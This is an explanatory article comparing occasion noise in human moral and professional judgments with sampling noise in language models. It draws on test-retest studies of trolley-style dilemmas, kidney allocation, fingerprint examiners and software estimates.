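# Occasion-to-occasion noise in human judgment and sampling noise in language models

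## What are occasion noise and sampling noise?

People do not always give the same answer when asked the same moral question twice, and neither do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a standard case from moral psychology, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A person asked whether the bystander should switch it may say yes one day and no a week later, having learned nothing relevant in between. A language model asked in exactly the same words in two fresh conversations, a second apart, may also say yes in one and no in the other.

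*Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, without a relevant reason for the change. *Sampling noise* is variation in a language model's answers to an identical prompt, which arises because software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Both produce sets of answers that should match but don't. They may have little else in common, and comparing them requires care about what counts as noise and what counts as asking the same question twice.

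### Noise and bias

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use "noise" to mean variability among judgments that should be identical. For example, two judges in one courthouse might give different sentences for the same crime, or one judge might decide differently in the morning and the afternoon. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, and noise is how far the errors scatter around that average. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman said that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose the right sentence is 24 months and three judges give 25, 27 and 29. Their errors are 1, 3 and 5 months, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. The variance of the errors, which is noise squared, is 2.67. Adding the two gives a mean squared error of 11.67.

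Unlike bias, scatter can be computed without knowing the right sentence. This makes it useful for moral questions such as the trolley case, which have no agreed answer. As Kahneman pointed out to Nesterak, noise is a statistical property that can't be found in any particular judgment, so measuring it takes more than one answer.

Applying this idea to morals raises a problem, because noise means *unwanted* variability, as Sibony stressed in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Perhaps nobody should want all moral opinions to be identical either, in which case differences between people are not obviously noise. It is much harder to defend one person's verdict on the trolley problem changing with the day of the week.

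The book divides noise into kinds, and judges again make the easiest example. *Level noise* is the difference in average severity between judges. *Pattern noise* is what remains when a judge treats particular cases more harshly or leniently than that judge's average would predict. Some of this is stable, as with a generally mild judge who always comes down hard on fraud. The rest is occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the scheme to radiation oncology, traces occasion noise to passing factors such as fatigue and time pressure, and gives the arithmetic: the squares of level noise and pattern noise add up to the square of the whole system's noise. Splitting pattern noise into its stable and passing parts gives

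$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

Most measurements of noise don't separate occasion noise from differences between people. Sibony described an investment firm that asked its analysts to value a company from the same set of accounts, and found that two valuations differed by 44 percent on average. No analyst valued the company twice, so we can't tell how much of that difference was occasion noise. Kahneman was mainly interested in variation across people. Noise within one person was a side matter for him, and he called it "very confusing" in the Nesterak interview.

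The same vocabulary works for language models if we treat different models as different judges. *Not Self-Decidable (2026)* applies it to a panel of four models. Where the answer was clear, every pair agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92 to 0.99, but on regulatory text kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. These figures measure agreement between different models. Sampling noise is the variation among one model's answers to the same question, and it corresponds to occasion noise in a human judge.

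### The lasting and the passing part of an answer

Suppose many people answer one question on a numerical scale, each on several occasions. Write the answer of person *i* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{it} = \mu + p_i + e_{it}$$

Here μ is the population mean. The term *p* is the person's deviation from that mean, which is the same on every occasion, and its variance across people, τ², is the *between-person variance*. The term *e* is occasion noise, which takes a new value each time, and its variance, σ², is the *within-person variance*. With only one question, level noise and stable pattern noise are combined in *p*. Someone who opposes switching the trolley may be strict about killing in general or especially averse to this case, and their answers would look the same either way.

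Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models judges the same way, with a bias that persists through every judgment of a given kind of case and occasion noise that is drawn anew for each judgment. Arbuzov's equation starts from the true quality of the candidate being judged. The trolley question has no agreed true value, so μ is only an average, and the whole population could be wrong. Arbuzov's judge also has no memory, so an equation of this form fits a language model better than it fits a person.

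The *test-retest correlation* is the correlation, across people, between answers on a first and a second occasion. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, a person's two answers have only *p* in common, so their covariance is τ². The answers on each occasion have variance τ² + σ². Dividing the one by the other gives

$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

This is the standard formula for reliability, and *Clarifying the reliability paradox* uses it to simulate how the two variances trade off. The formula assumes that each person's true value stays fixed between the sessions, as *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* explains. It is just as important that the two draws are independent, because people who remember and repeat their first answer will raise the correlation.

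People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley case have a correlation of about 0.66 between sessions about a week apart. Taken at face value, this means that lasting differences between people account for 66% of the variance and occasions account for the other 34%. On a seven-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the total variance is 4, the within-person part is 1.36, and occasion noise has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The gap between one person's two answers then has a standard deviation of 1.65 points, a bit more than half the 2.83 points for the gap between two strangers' answers. Answers to personality questionnaires are more stable. *From Prompts to Constructs (2025)* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a well-tested questionnaire, which by the same formula leaves 16 to 24% of the variance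 to occasions.

The correlation also depends on how much people disagree with one another. If the spread of their lasting views were halved and each person stayed just as unsteady, a correlation of 0.66 would fall to 0.33. A low correlation can therefore mean either that people waver or that they hold similar views. The problem is worse for a single language model, because there is no population and so no τ². One can instead measure the spread of the model's answers directly, or its *flip rate*, the share of repeated questions on which the second answer falls on the opposite side from the first. Both measures also work for people, which makes them better candidates for a common scale.

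### Instances and trajectories

A language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software then either draws a candidate at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one, and repeats the step with the new word added. A setting called *temperature* flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. An *instance* is one run of the model, which starts from the same weights as every other run and shares no memory with them. Models are *stateless*, meaning that nothing from one conversation carries into the next unless a product adds a memory feature.

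A language model that samples its words gives varying answers even when its weights stay the same. A scoring formula doesn't vary this way, so it fits what Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly in 2021, that algorithms eliminate noise because a machine "will churn out the same judgments" as long as nobody changes the algorithm.

A *trajectory* is one continuous history, of a person or of a model run, in which earlier answers can affect later ones. A person has a single trajectory that lasts a lifetime. A model instance's trajectory ends with the conversation, and a researcher can start thousands from the same point. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million separate calls, each a fresh conversation at temperature 1. Huang notes that such calls cannot coordinate. When they agree across different wordings, the agreement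 has to come from a stable disposition in the model. A person's repeated answer may come from a stable disposition or from memory of the earlier answer.

### What it takes to ask the same question twice

Lin (2026) observes in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that test-retest studies of people normally measure whether a trait is stable over time. For a stateless model, the same procedure measures how much the process of generating an answer varies on a given input. The two measurements share a name because nobody can make the second one on people.

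An *exact rerun* starts from the same state with the same input. This is more or less routine with a language model, though Lin warns that answers can differ even at temperature zero, because of rounding differences in the hardware or because the provider has updated the model without notice. An exact rerun is impossible with a person, because nobody can restore a respondent's earlier mood or erase their memory of the question.

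A *later repeat* means asking the same question again after some time has passed, as in the usual test-retest design for people. Time has no effect on a language model with fixed weights and no memory, so a run next month is just another exact rerun. In practice, the weights or the surrounding software may have changed by then. Huang found that one diagnostic for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a measure related to the order of the answer options, changed by 0.09 over seven weeks.

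A *changed-context repeat* keeps the substance of the question and alters something incidental, such as the wording, the order of the options or the temperature of the room. Researchers can use it with both people and language models. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash (2026)* separates these repeats from exact reruns. For repeatability, the study compares the meanings of 30 answers to one prompt, which makes 435 pairs. For reproducibility, it averages the 30 answers to each of five variants of the prompt and compares the five averages. Averaging first removes most of the sampling noise, so the remaining differences mainly reflect the changes to the prompt.

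The distinction matters because human occasion noise mixes two things that one can separate in a model. Call everything about a person at the moment of asking their state: mood, fatigue, what they read that morning. The within-person variance then splits as

$$\sigma^2 = \text{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid \text{state})\big] + \text{Var}\big(\text{E}[Y \mid \text{state}]\big)$$

The first term is how much the answer would vary on exact reruns from the same state, averaged over states. The second is how much the typical answer varies from state to state. Researchers studying people can observe only the sum. A person with exactly one possible answer in any given state would still show occasion noise, because they would never be in the same state on two occasions.

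Language models can give nearly the same answer each time a question is repeated exactly, yet answer differently when it is put in a logically equivalent form. Huang had models rate the courses of action in each dilemma under many such forms, and subtracted the sampling variance within each form from the spread across forms. On a scale from −1 to +1, the remaining spread ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across the model configurations in the main study. In a side test of an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, repeating a form usually changed nothing (the median spread was zero), while the spread between forms was 0.345. The fair counterpart of human occasion noise is therefore sampling noise plus the variation added by incidental changes of context. A comparison that uses sampling noise alone will tend to make the model look steadier than it is.

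### Changes of mind, verdicts and values

People sometimes change their answer for a reason, such as having thought about the case again or been persuaded by a friend. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, distinguish such "legitimate" changes from arbitrary ones due to causes such as inattention and tiredness, and want AI systems that learn from human feedback to follow only the legitimate ones. They asked people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session. They shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them to keep participants from recognising the repeats, so these were both later repeats and changed-context repeats. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

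A reasoned change is a shift in *p*, and noise is a new draw of *e*. Two sessions are not enough to distinguish them, but three or more can help. If *p* stays the same and the noise is independent, the first session should correlate as well with the third as with the second. If *p* undergoes lasting shifts, these accumulate and make sessions further apart less alike. Keswani and colleagues found some lasting shifts. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, and agreement between two sessions' models fell as the time between the sessions grew. But a lasting shift is not necessarily a reasoned one. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on, which could be because they were settling on a considered view or because they were bored.

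An exact rerun of a language model removes this difficulty. Each run may produce an argument for its verdict, but nothing relevant differs between the runs, so no reason can account for a yes in one and a no in another.

Someone can also care steadily about saving lives, a general value, and still waver in their verdict on this trolley case. Averaging over several questions should bring out the steadier part, by an amount that depends on what *p* consists of. Take six questions, each with a test-retest correlation of 0.66. If one general value drives all six lasting deviations, averaging cuts the noise variance to a sixth and leaves the lasting part whole, so the correlation for the average rises to 0.92. If the lasting deviations are six unrelated reactions to six cases, they average out as fast as the noise does, and the correlation stays at 0.66. Both figures hold only if the noise is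 independent from question to question. A bad mood that affects a whole session would not average out and would lower both correlations.

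## How often do people change their moral judgments without a reason?

Few researchers have asked the same people the same moral question twice just to see whether their answers change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, knew of only one earlier study that had addressed this directly. They gave participants six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can prevent several deaths by causing one. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a seven-point scale, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning "neither". They rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, and a third time 6 to 8 days after that. The analysis covers 288 people for the first two waves and 241 for the third. The researchers changed the characters' names between waves to make the stories harder to recognise, but each person rated the dilemmas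 in the same order every time.

Between the first two waves, 49% of ratings changed. 14% crossed the midpoint, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call a reversal, 6% moved off the midpoint, 5% moved onto it, and 24% changed only in strength. Most reversals were more than small shifts around the midpoint. The average reversal was 3.56 points, and the largest possible change was 6.

| What the person could do | Correlation, waves 1–2 | Shifts, waves 1–2 | Reversals, waves 1–2 | Correlation, waves 2–3 | Reversals, waves 2–3 |
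|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 0.68 | 17% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 0.65 | 16% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 0.85 | 7% |
| Kill a patient in surgery and give the organs to five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 0.69 | 6% |
| Kill one fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 0.74 | 15% |
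| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 0.77 | 10% |
| All six | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 0.74 | 12% |

The gas dilemma is the most similar of the six to switching the trolley, and one person in five reversed their judgment of it within about a week. The surgery dilemma had the fewest changes but a below-average correlation. As described earlier, this happens because even a little noise lowers the correlation a lot when people hardly differ from one another on a case.

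Answers became steadier by the third wave. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis on the same data, Rehren (2020) used only the 241 people who completed all three waves, and the correlation between their ratings still rose from 0.67 to 0.74, so the increase wasn't caused by less steady people dropping out. Participants may have been settling on a view or remembering their earlier ratings.

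The reversals were spread across many people. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of people never reversed their judgment, 33% reversed once, 16% twice and about 5% three or four times. If everyone had the same independent 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, the figures would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. The actual distribution is only slightly more uneven.

### Did people have reasons for changing?

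A week is long enough to think about a dilemma or discuss it with a friend, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used three tests to look for signs that people had changed their answers for reasons.

The most informative evidence comes from the third wave. People who had shifted between the first and second waves were more likely to shift again between the second and third, although someone who changes their mind because of a good argument should usually keep the new view. Their odds of shifting again were 3.11 times those of people who had not shifted earlier. For changes of verdict, the odds were 4.94 times as high.

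Noise would produce this pattern. Suppose a person says yes to a question with a fixed probability *q*, and each answer is an independent draw. If their first two answers differ, yes-then-no and no-then-yes are equally likely. A third answer differs from the second with probability 1 − *q* if the second was a yes, and *q* if it was a no. These average to one half, whatever *q* is, so half of those who reverse once should reverse back. If the overall reversal rate is 14%, only about 8% of those who don't reverse the first time should reverse the second time.

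There is another possible explanation for the repeat changes. Some people may be more open to argument than others, and may have changed their minds twice for good reasons. The direction of the changes helps here. If a rating rises by two points because of noise, the second draw was probably a high one, the first was probably a low one, or both, and the third rating should on average fall halfway back. If the rise reflects a lasting change of view, the third rating should stay where the second was. With noise of variance σ² on each occasion and lasting changes of variance ω² between occasions, the slope relating one change to the next is

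$$b = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 + \omega^2}$$

The correlation between successive changes would be −0.5 if they were pure noise and 0 if they were all lasting. Rehren found −0.39. If this was calculated from signed changes, noise accounts for about 78% of the variance in the rating changes and lasting change for about 22%. The split is rough because it assumes that answers were equally noisy in every wave, and the third wave was probably less noisy. Even so, it suggests that noise explains much more of the change than reasons do, particularly since people's ratings can change lastingly without a reason.

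If revisions come from reflection, people who seek out opposing evidence, enjoy thinking or override their first impulse should revise their judgments more often. As a second test, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured these three tendencies with questionnaires and short puzzles. None of them predicted shifts. One weakly predicted more changes of verdict, and another weakly predicted fewer. I would not put much weight on these results, since the scale for enjoying thought had poor internal consistency, and reflective people may have settled their views before the study began.

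For the third test, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Of the participants, 46.5% said they had, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind as a result. People who reported this and did change a rating accounted for 16.7% of the shifts between the first two waves, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. The researchers point out that people often misjudge why they change their minds, but these results give little evidence that reasons caused most of the changes.

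Something else about the occasion, such as mood, tiredness or the order of the questions, may have caused the reversals. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that order probably does affect verdicts on marginal cases. It finds the evidence that disgust and cleanliness affect verdicts unconvincing, because of publication bias and failed replications. Order can't explain the reversals in the dilemma study, since each person saw the dilemmas in the same order every time.

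### Other moral questions and longer gaps

In the earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues asked 122 adults for yes-or-no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas, and asked again at least eight days later. The correlation was also 0.66, but Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated answers to single dilemmas and then averaged the correlations. Averaging answers first removes some of the noise, so the correlation for single answers in the earlier study was probably below 0.66.

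Dilemmas are designed to be hard, and one might expect plainer moral questions to get steadier answers. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how far people agree with general statements, for example that it is wrong for some children to inherit a fortune when others get none. It groups the statements under harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren compares three sets of retests:

- Graham and colleagues retested 123 students after an average of 37 days and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for the five groups.
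- Curry and colleagues retested 137 people, with an average age of 53, after a month. Their correlations were lower, at 0.46 to 0.75.
- Hatemi and colleagues questioned 127 people three times. The average correlations for single statements were 0.68 to 0.73 over the first two and a half years, and 0.73 to 0.83 over the following year.

The gap between the first two sets shows how much a retest correlation can depend on the sample. The dilemma results fall within the range of these figures, so judgments about dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable.

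The third set also shows that the length of the gap matters little. Over two and a half years, 13 to 20% of answers switched between agreement and disagreement, depending on the group of statements, compared with 10 to 15% over one year. These rates are close to the 14% and 12% for dilemmas over about a week. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but steady drift in people's views should have produced far more reversals in two and a half years than in a week. Successive changes on the questionnaire also tended to offset each other, with a slope of −0.32.

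More recent data suggest that this unsteadiness isn't limited to moral judgments. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a retest correlation of 0.612 for single answers to 49 general survey questions, from 2,058 people who answered twice about four weeks apart. This is after subtracting each question's average on each occasion, so that differences between popular and unpopular answers don't inflate the correlation.

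### Easy cases and close calls

With only two or three answers per person, it is hard to tell a firm view from an answer repeated by chance. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected many more by asking participants, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. Three of these six were meant to be easy and three controversial. The paper's first study analysed 19 people. The second analysed 52 and showed them each repeated pair twice per session, with the patients and the facts about them in a new order.

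In the second study, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Consistency was higher in the first study, at 90 to 95% on the pairs meant to be controversial, although participants largely agreed with each other on two of those three.

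How often people depart from their usual choice differs from how often they change their answer between two occasions. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Participants varied considerably in how consistent they were, and accounting for this lowers the average flip rate on the controversial pairs to about 17 to 20%, similar to the rate for the gas dilemma.

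People changed their answers most often on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact about a patient, then used those weights to score the patients in the repeated pairs. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The number of facts on which the patients differed didn't explain the changes.

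Keswani and colleagues found the same link between difficulty and instability among 404 people, and concluded that the instability is not just "random noise". But random noise would produce this link too. Suppose that each time a person compares two patients, noise with a standard deviation of one unit shifts the difference between their scores. If the underlying difference is two units, the person will pick the lower-scoring patient about 2% of the time. If it is half a unit, the same noise will make them do so about 31% of the time. Agreement between sessions also declined over time, which is better evidence of real change, but the correlation with elapsed time was only −0.12.

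People can waver like this and still resist persuasion. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes people see as moral tend to withstand a direct challenge.

### Are general values steadier?

Psychologists who study values usually ask about broad goals rather than particular cases. Shalom Schwartz's theory, the most widely used, originally listed ten values, including benevolence, security, achievement and power. One common questionnaire describes fictional people who hold these values and asks respondents how much each person is like them. Researchers normally retest respondents years later.

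Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave this questionnaire to 270 people three times at four-year intervals. The participants were aged 20 to 28. Correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They described the participants' value priorities as "highly stable", except that conservation values became less stable among women after age 50. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, also found moderate to high stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions.

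Some panels give lower figures. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, found correlations of around 0.5 in a German panel when participants were in their twenties, rising to between 0.64 and 0.72 for three of the four broad values by their mid to late forties. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, by Leijen and colleagues, reported an average correlation in a Dutch panel of about 0.54 over one year, 0.53 over three years and 0.44 over twelve.

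The Dutch figures make it possible to separate noise from lasting change. If values were changing fast enough to bring the correlation down to 0.54 in a single year, almost nothing would be left after twelve. Instead, most of the loss is there after one year and the correlation declines slowly from then on. Suppose the correlation after *t* years is

$$r(t) = \rho\, s^{t}$$

where ρ is the share of variance that is not noise, and *s* is the correlation of people's lasting values from one year to the next. The one-year and twelve-year figures give ρ ≈ 0.55 and *s* ≈ 0.98. The formula then predicts 0.52 for three years, almost exactly what Leijen and colleagues found. On this reading, about 45% of the variance in a value score is noise, while people's lasting values still correlate at about 0.8 after twelve years.

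So a value score can be about as noisy as a verdict on a dilemma, and the lasting part of it can persist for a decade. Where value scores are steadier than verdicts, part of the reason is that a score usually averages several answers. The earlier example of six questions covered the two extremes, in which the answers share one general value or have nothing in common. For anything in between, split the lasting variance into a part *c* that comes from a general disposition and a part *d* that is specific to each question. The retest correlation of an average over *k* questions is then

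$$R_k = \frac{c + d/k}{c + (d + \sigma^2)/k}$$

If the correlation for a single question is 0.66 and the lasting variance is split equally between *c* and *d*, an average over 6 questions has a correlation of 0.87, and an average over 20 has one of 0.95. Averaging does not make the individual verdicts any steadier. Someone's general outlook can therefore be very stable even if they reverse their verdict on one dilemma in seven.

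### Could it all be measurement error?

Perhaps people's real moral judgments are steady and the studies measure them badly. Participants may click carelessly, misread the scale, or not take outlandish stories about sharks and terrorists seriously. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise this objection themselves. In their study, 67 of 461 people in the first wave and 68 of 356 in the second failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions. The researchers excluded them, but a single check won't catch every careless participant.

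The kidney studies give the best evidence against carelessness as the main cause. A careless participant would choose at random on easy pairs as well as hard ones, and half of those random choices would go against their usual answer. Since participants departed from their usual answer on at most 1% of easy pairs, no more than about 2% of their choices can have been random. Random choices at that rate would explain only about one percentage point of the 12 to 14% departure rate on controversial pairs. Accidental choices don't explain the rest either. When Boerstler and colleagues asked participants in the second study to confirm every choice, they changed less than 2% of them. Discarding quick answers didn't raise consistency, which was 93.1% across all repeated pairs and 92.1% for answers that took at least nine seconds. On controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that departed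 from their usual choice.

The objection is stronger against the dilemma study. A group of people who always answered at random can't explain the results. A random pair of ratings crosses the midpoint 37% of the time, so such people would have to make up 37% of the sample to produce the observed reversals. About 65% of participants would then never have reversed, compared with the 46% observed, and 14% would have reversed three times or more, compared with the 5% observed. Occasional lapses by everyone are harder to rule out. Few people reversed on the surgery dilemma, but those who did moved by an average of 4.55 points, most of the length of the scale. Some of them may have confused its two ends. The true rate of changed verdicts could well be somewhat below the observed 14%.

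People reverse their answers about as often on the questionnaire's ordinary moral statements, so the artificial stories are probably not the main source of the instability. But none of these participants was deciding who would actually live or die, and people might be more consistent when the stakes are real. Professionals who judge real cases provide a better test of that.

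## How consistent are judges, doctors and other professionals with themselves?

Professionals make judgments with serious consequences, and they have training and experience that the participants in dilemma studies lack. But they almost never judge the same real case twice under the same conditions, so to measure their occasion noise, researchers usually have to show them a duplicate case later in the same session or after weeks or months.

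Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals twice judged the same realistic versions of their everyday cases. Most of the studies came from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources management and business. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives Ashton's average correlation between first and second judgments as 0.78 across all fields and 0.73 in medicine. Medical doctors averaged 0.76 and clinical psychologists 0.70, while meteorologists forecasting hail reached 0.93. Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager" because the studies varied so much in design and quality.

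These correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.66 for moral dilemmas. That figure describes many people answering one question, whereas a professional's consistency usually describes one person judging many cases. If κ² is the variance of a professional's typical judgments from case to case, the correlation is

$$r_{\text{cases}} = \frac{\kappa^2}{\kappa^2 + \sigma^2}$$

A correlation of 0.78 therefore means that 22% of the variance in a professional's judgments is occasion noise. But the correlation depends heavily on the mix of cases. A doctor who sees both healthy and gravely ill patients will have a high correlation even with a lot of noise, but would have a much lower one if every patient were borderline. Hail forecasters may be more consistent than psychologists, or they may just get more clear-cut cases.

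Colleagues doing the same task can also differ in how consistent they are with themselves. Levi (1989) asked nine nuclear medicine physicians to judge the probability that patients had coronary artery disease. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists 280 cases for this study, with 60 repeats. The physicians' correlations with their own earlier judgments ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Pathologists rating the severity of biopsy results seem to be less consistent. A blog post about noise by Collins gives the correlation between their repeated ratings as 0.63, and a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman and three colleagues gives it as 0.61. With either figure, more than a third of the variance in their ratings comes from the occasion.

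Ashton found that average reliability differed between studies that repeated cases within a session and studies that repeated the task days or months later. A second judgment in the same session is closer to an exact rerun because the professional's state has changed little, but the professional is more likely to remember the first answer than after a longer gap.

### Fingerprint examiners

One of the most informative duplicate studies is *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012). It retested 72 examiners after about seven months, using 25 pairs of prints that each had seen in the first test. Each pair had a latent print, the kind people leave by accident at a crime scene, and a clearer print from a known person. Examiners could decide that the two came from the same finger, decide that they didn't, or reach no conclusion.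 Nobody told them that they had seen the pairs before, and memory probably played little part because each examiner had originally received about 100 pairs.

Fingerprint examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and about 90% of their exclusions. Most changes were between a definite conclusion and no conclusion. In a random set of pairs from the same finger, examiners changed 9 of their 265 identifications to exclusions. In 645 repeats of pairs from different fingers, no examiner switched to a false identification.

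As with the kidney allocation choices, people were less consistent on hard cases. The examiners had rated the difficulty of each comparison themselves:

| First decision | Rated difficulty | Same examiner repeats it | Another examiner reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Obvious to medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification | Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion | Obvious to medium | 88% | 77% |
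| Exclusion | Difficult or very difficult | 70% | 50% |

The study also allows a comparison of occasion noise with lasting differences between examiners. For pairs from different fingers, one examiner's two decisions differed about 70% as often as two different examiners' decisions did. Suppose an examiner excludes a particular pair with probability *q*, and the average of *q* over all examiners is $\bar q$. The same examiner's two decisions will differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and two randomly chosen examiners' decisions will differ with probability $2\bar q(1-\bar q)$. These are twice the within-person variance and twice the total variance, so

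$$\frac{\text{disagreement with oneself}}{\text{disagreement with others}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \approx 0.7$$

This means about 70% of the variance in decisions about the same pair is occasion noise, and the test-retest correlation across examiners is only about 0.3. Yet examiners changed 14% of their decisions on these pairs, the same as the share of moral judgments that crossed the midpoint in the dilemma study. The correlation is much lower for examiners mainly because they agree with one another much more than people do about sacrificial dilemmas, but also because two-way decisions give lower correlations than seven-point ratings.

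The remaining 30% reflects real differences between examiners. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) found that some examiners need measurably more evidence than others to reach a conclusion, perhaps because they differ in skill or tolerance for risk. Much of the variability left after accounting for the images and these different thresholds came from examiners' inconsistency with themselves.

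Inconsistency also explains many of fingerprint examiners' mistakes. Ulery and colleagues retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly excluded a matching pair, and only 30% of these errors recurred. Because the cases were chosen for having gone wrong the first time, most of the errors should disappear on a retest if they come from noise. Another examiner would have made the same mistake about 19% of the time, which suggests that some of the repeated errors came from the difficulty of the images and some from a lasting tendency in the examiner.

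The time between judgments made little difference. Examiners gave the same answer to the preliminary question of whether a latent print was good enough for an identification 92.2% of the time after a median of seven days and 89.7% after seven months. As with moral judgments, most of the inconsistency appeared within days, so steady drift explains little of it.

### Software estimates

Estimates in hours reveal small changes in judgment that are hidden when fingerprint examiners choose from a few categories. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven experienced software professionals to estimate how long they would need to complete various programming tasks. Each gave 60 estimates over three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, in different sessions, and the researchers assumed that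 nobody would recognise them among so many others.

The higher of a person's two estimates exceeded the lower by an average of 71% and a median of 50%. Only 7 of the 42 pairs of estimates were identical, and one professional estimated 80 hours for a task in one session and 30 hours in another. The average inconsistency was higher for tasks estimated at more than eight hours both times, so small tasks don't explain it. The task descriptions were more precise than usual, so estimates in ordinary work may be even less consistent.

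The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, but this pools tasks that take an hour with tasks that take a week. Grimstad and Jørgensen published all the individual estimates, so people can be compared on the same task instead. On a log scale, where equal ratios count equally, about 40% of the variance among estimates of a task came from changes within a person and about 60% from lasting differences between people. That gives a test-retest correlation of about 0.6, defined in the same way as the 0.66 for moral dilemmas. With only seven people and six tasks, the true figure could be quite different.

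Grimstad and Jørgensen found that the median inconsistency between the two occasions fell from 50% for individual tasks to 36% for each person's total across the six tasks. Six independent errors of similar size would have cancelled out more. But the largest tasks dominated the totals, so the smaller reduction doesn't show that a person's errors shared a common cause.

### Estimating inconsistency without duplicates

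Researchers can put a rough limit on occasion noise even when no case appears twice. They fit a simple weighted formula that predicts each person's judgments from the facts that person had about each case. In Levi's study, for example, the formula would use five facts about each patient to predict the physician's estimate of the chance of heart disease. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the person's actual judgments shows how closely the person followed a fixed rule.

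Across studies of this type, Kaufmann and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.83 for experts and 0.71 for students. Squaring the experts' figure gives 0.69, so the formulas left about 31% of the variance in their judgments unexplained. Some of this is occasion noise, and some comes from consistent habits that a simple formula misses, such as treating two symptoms as alarming only when they occur together. So 31% is roughly the most that occasion noise could account for. The 22% implied by Ashton's average is below that, although the two figures come from different sets of studies. The true limit may be a bit higher, because a formula fitted to few cases, with many facts about each, will match some of the noise by chance.

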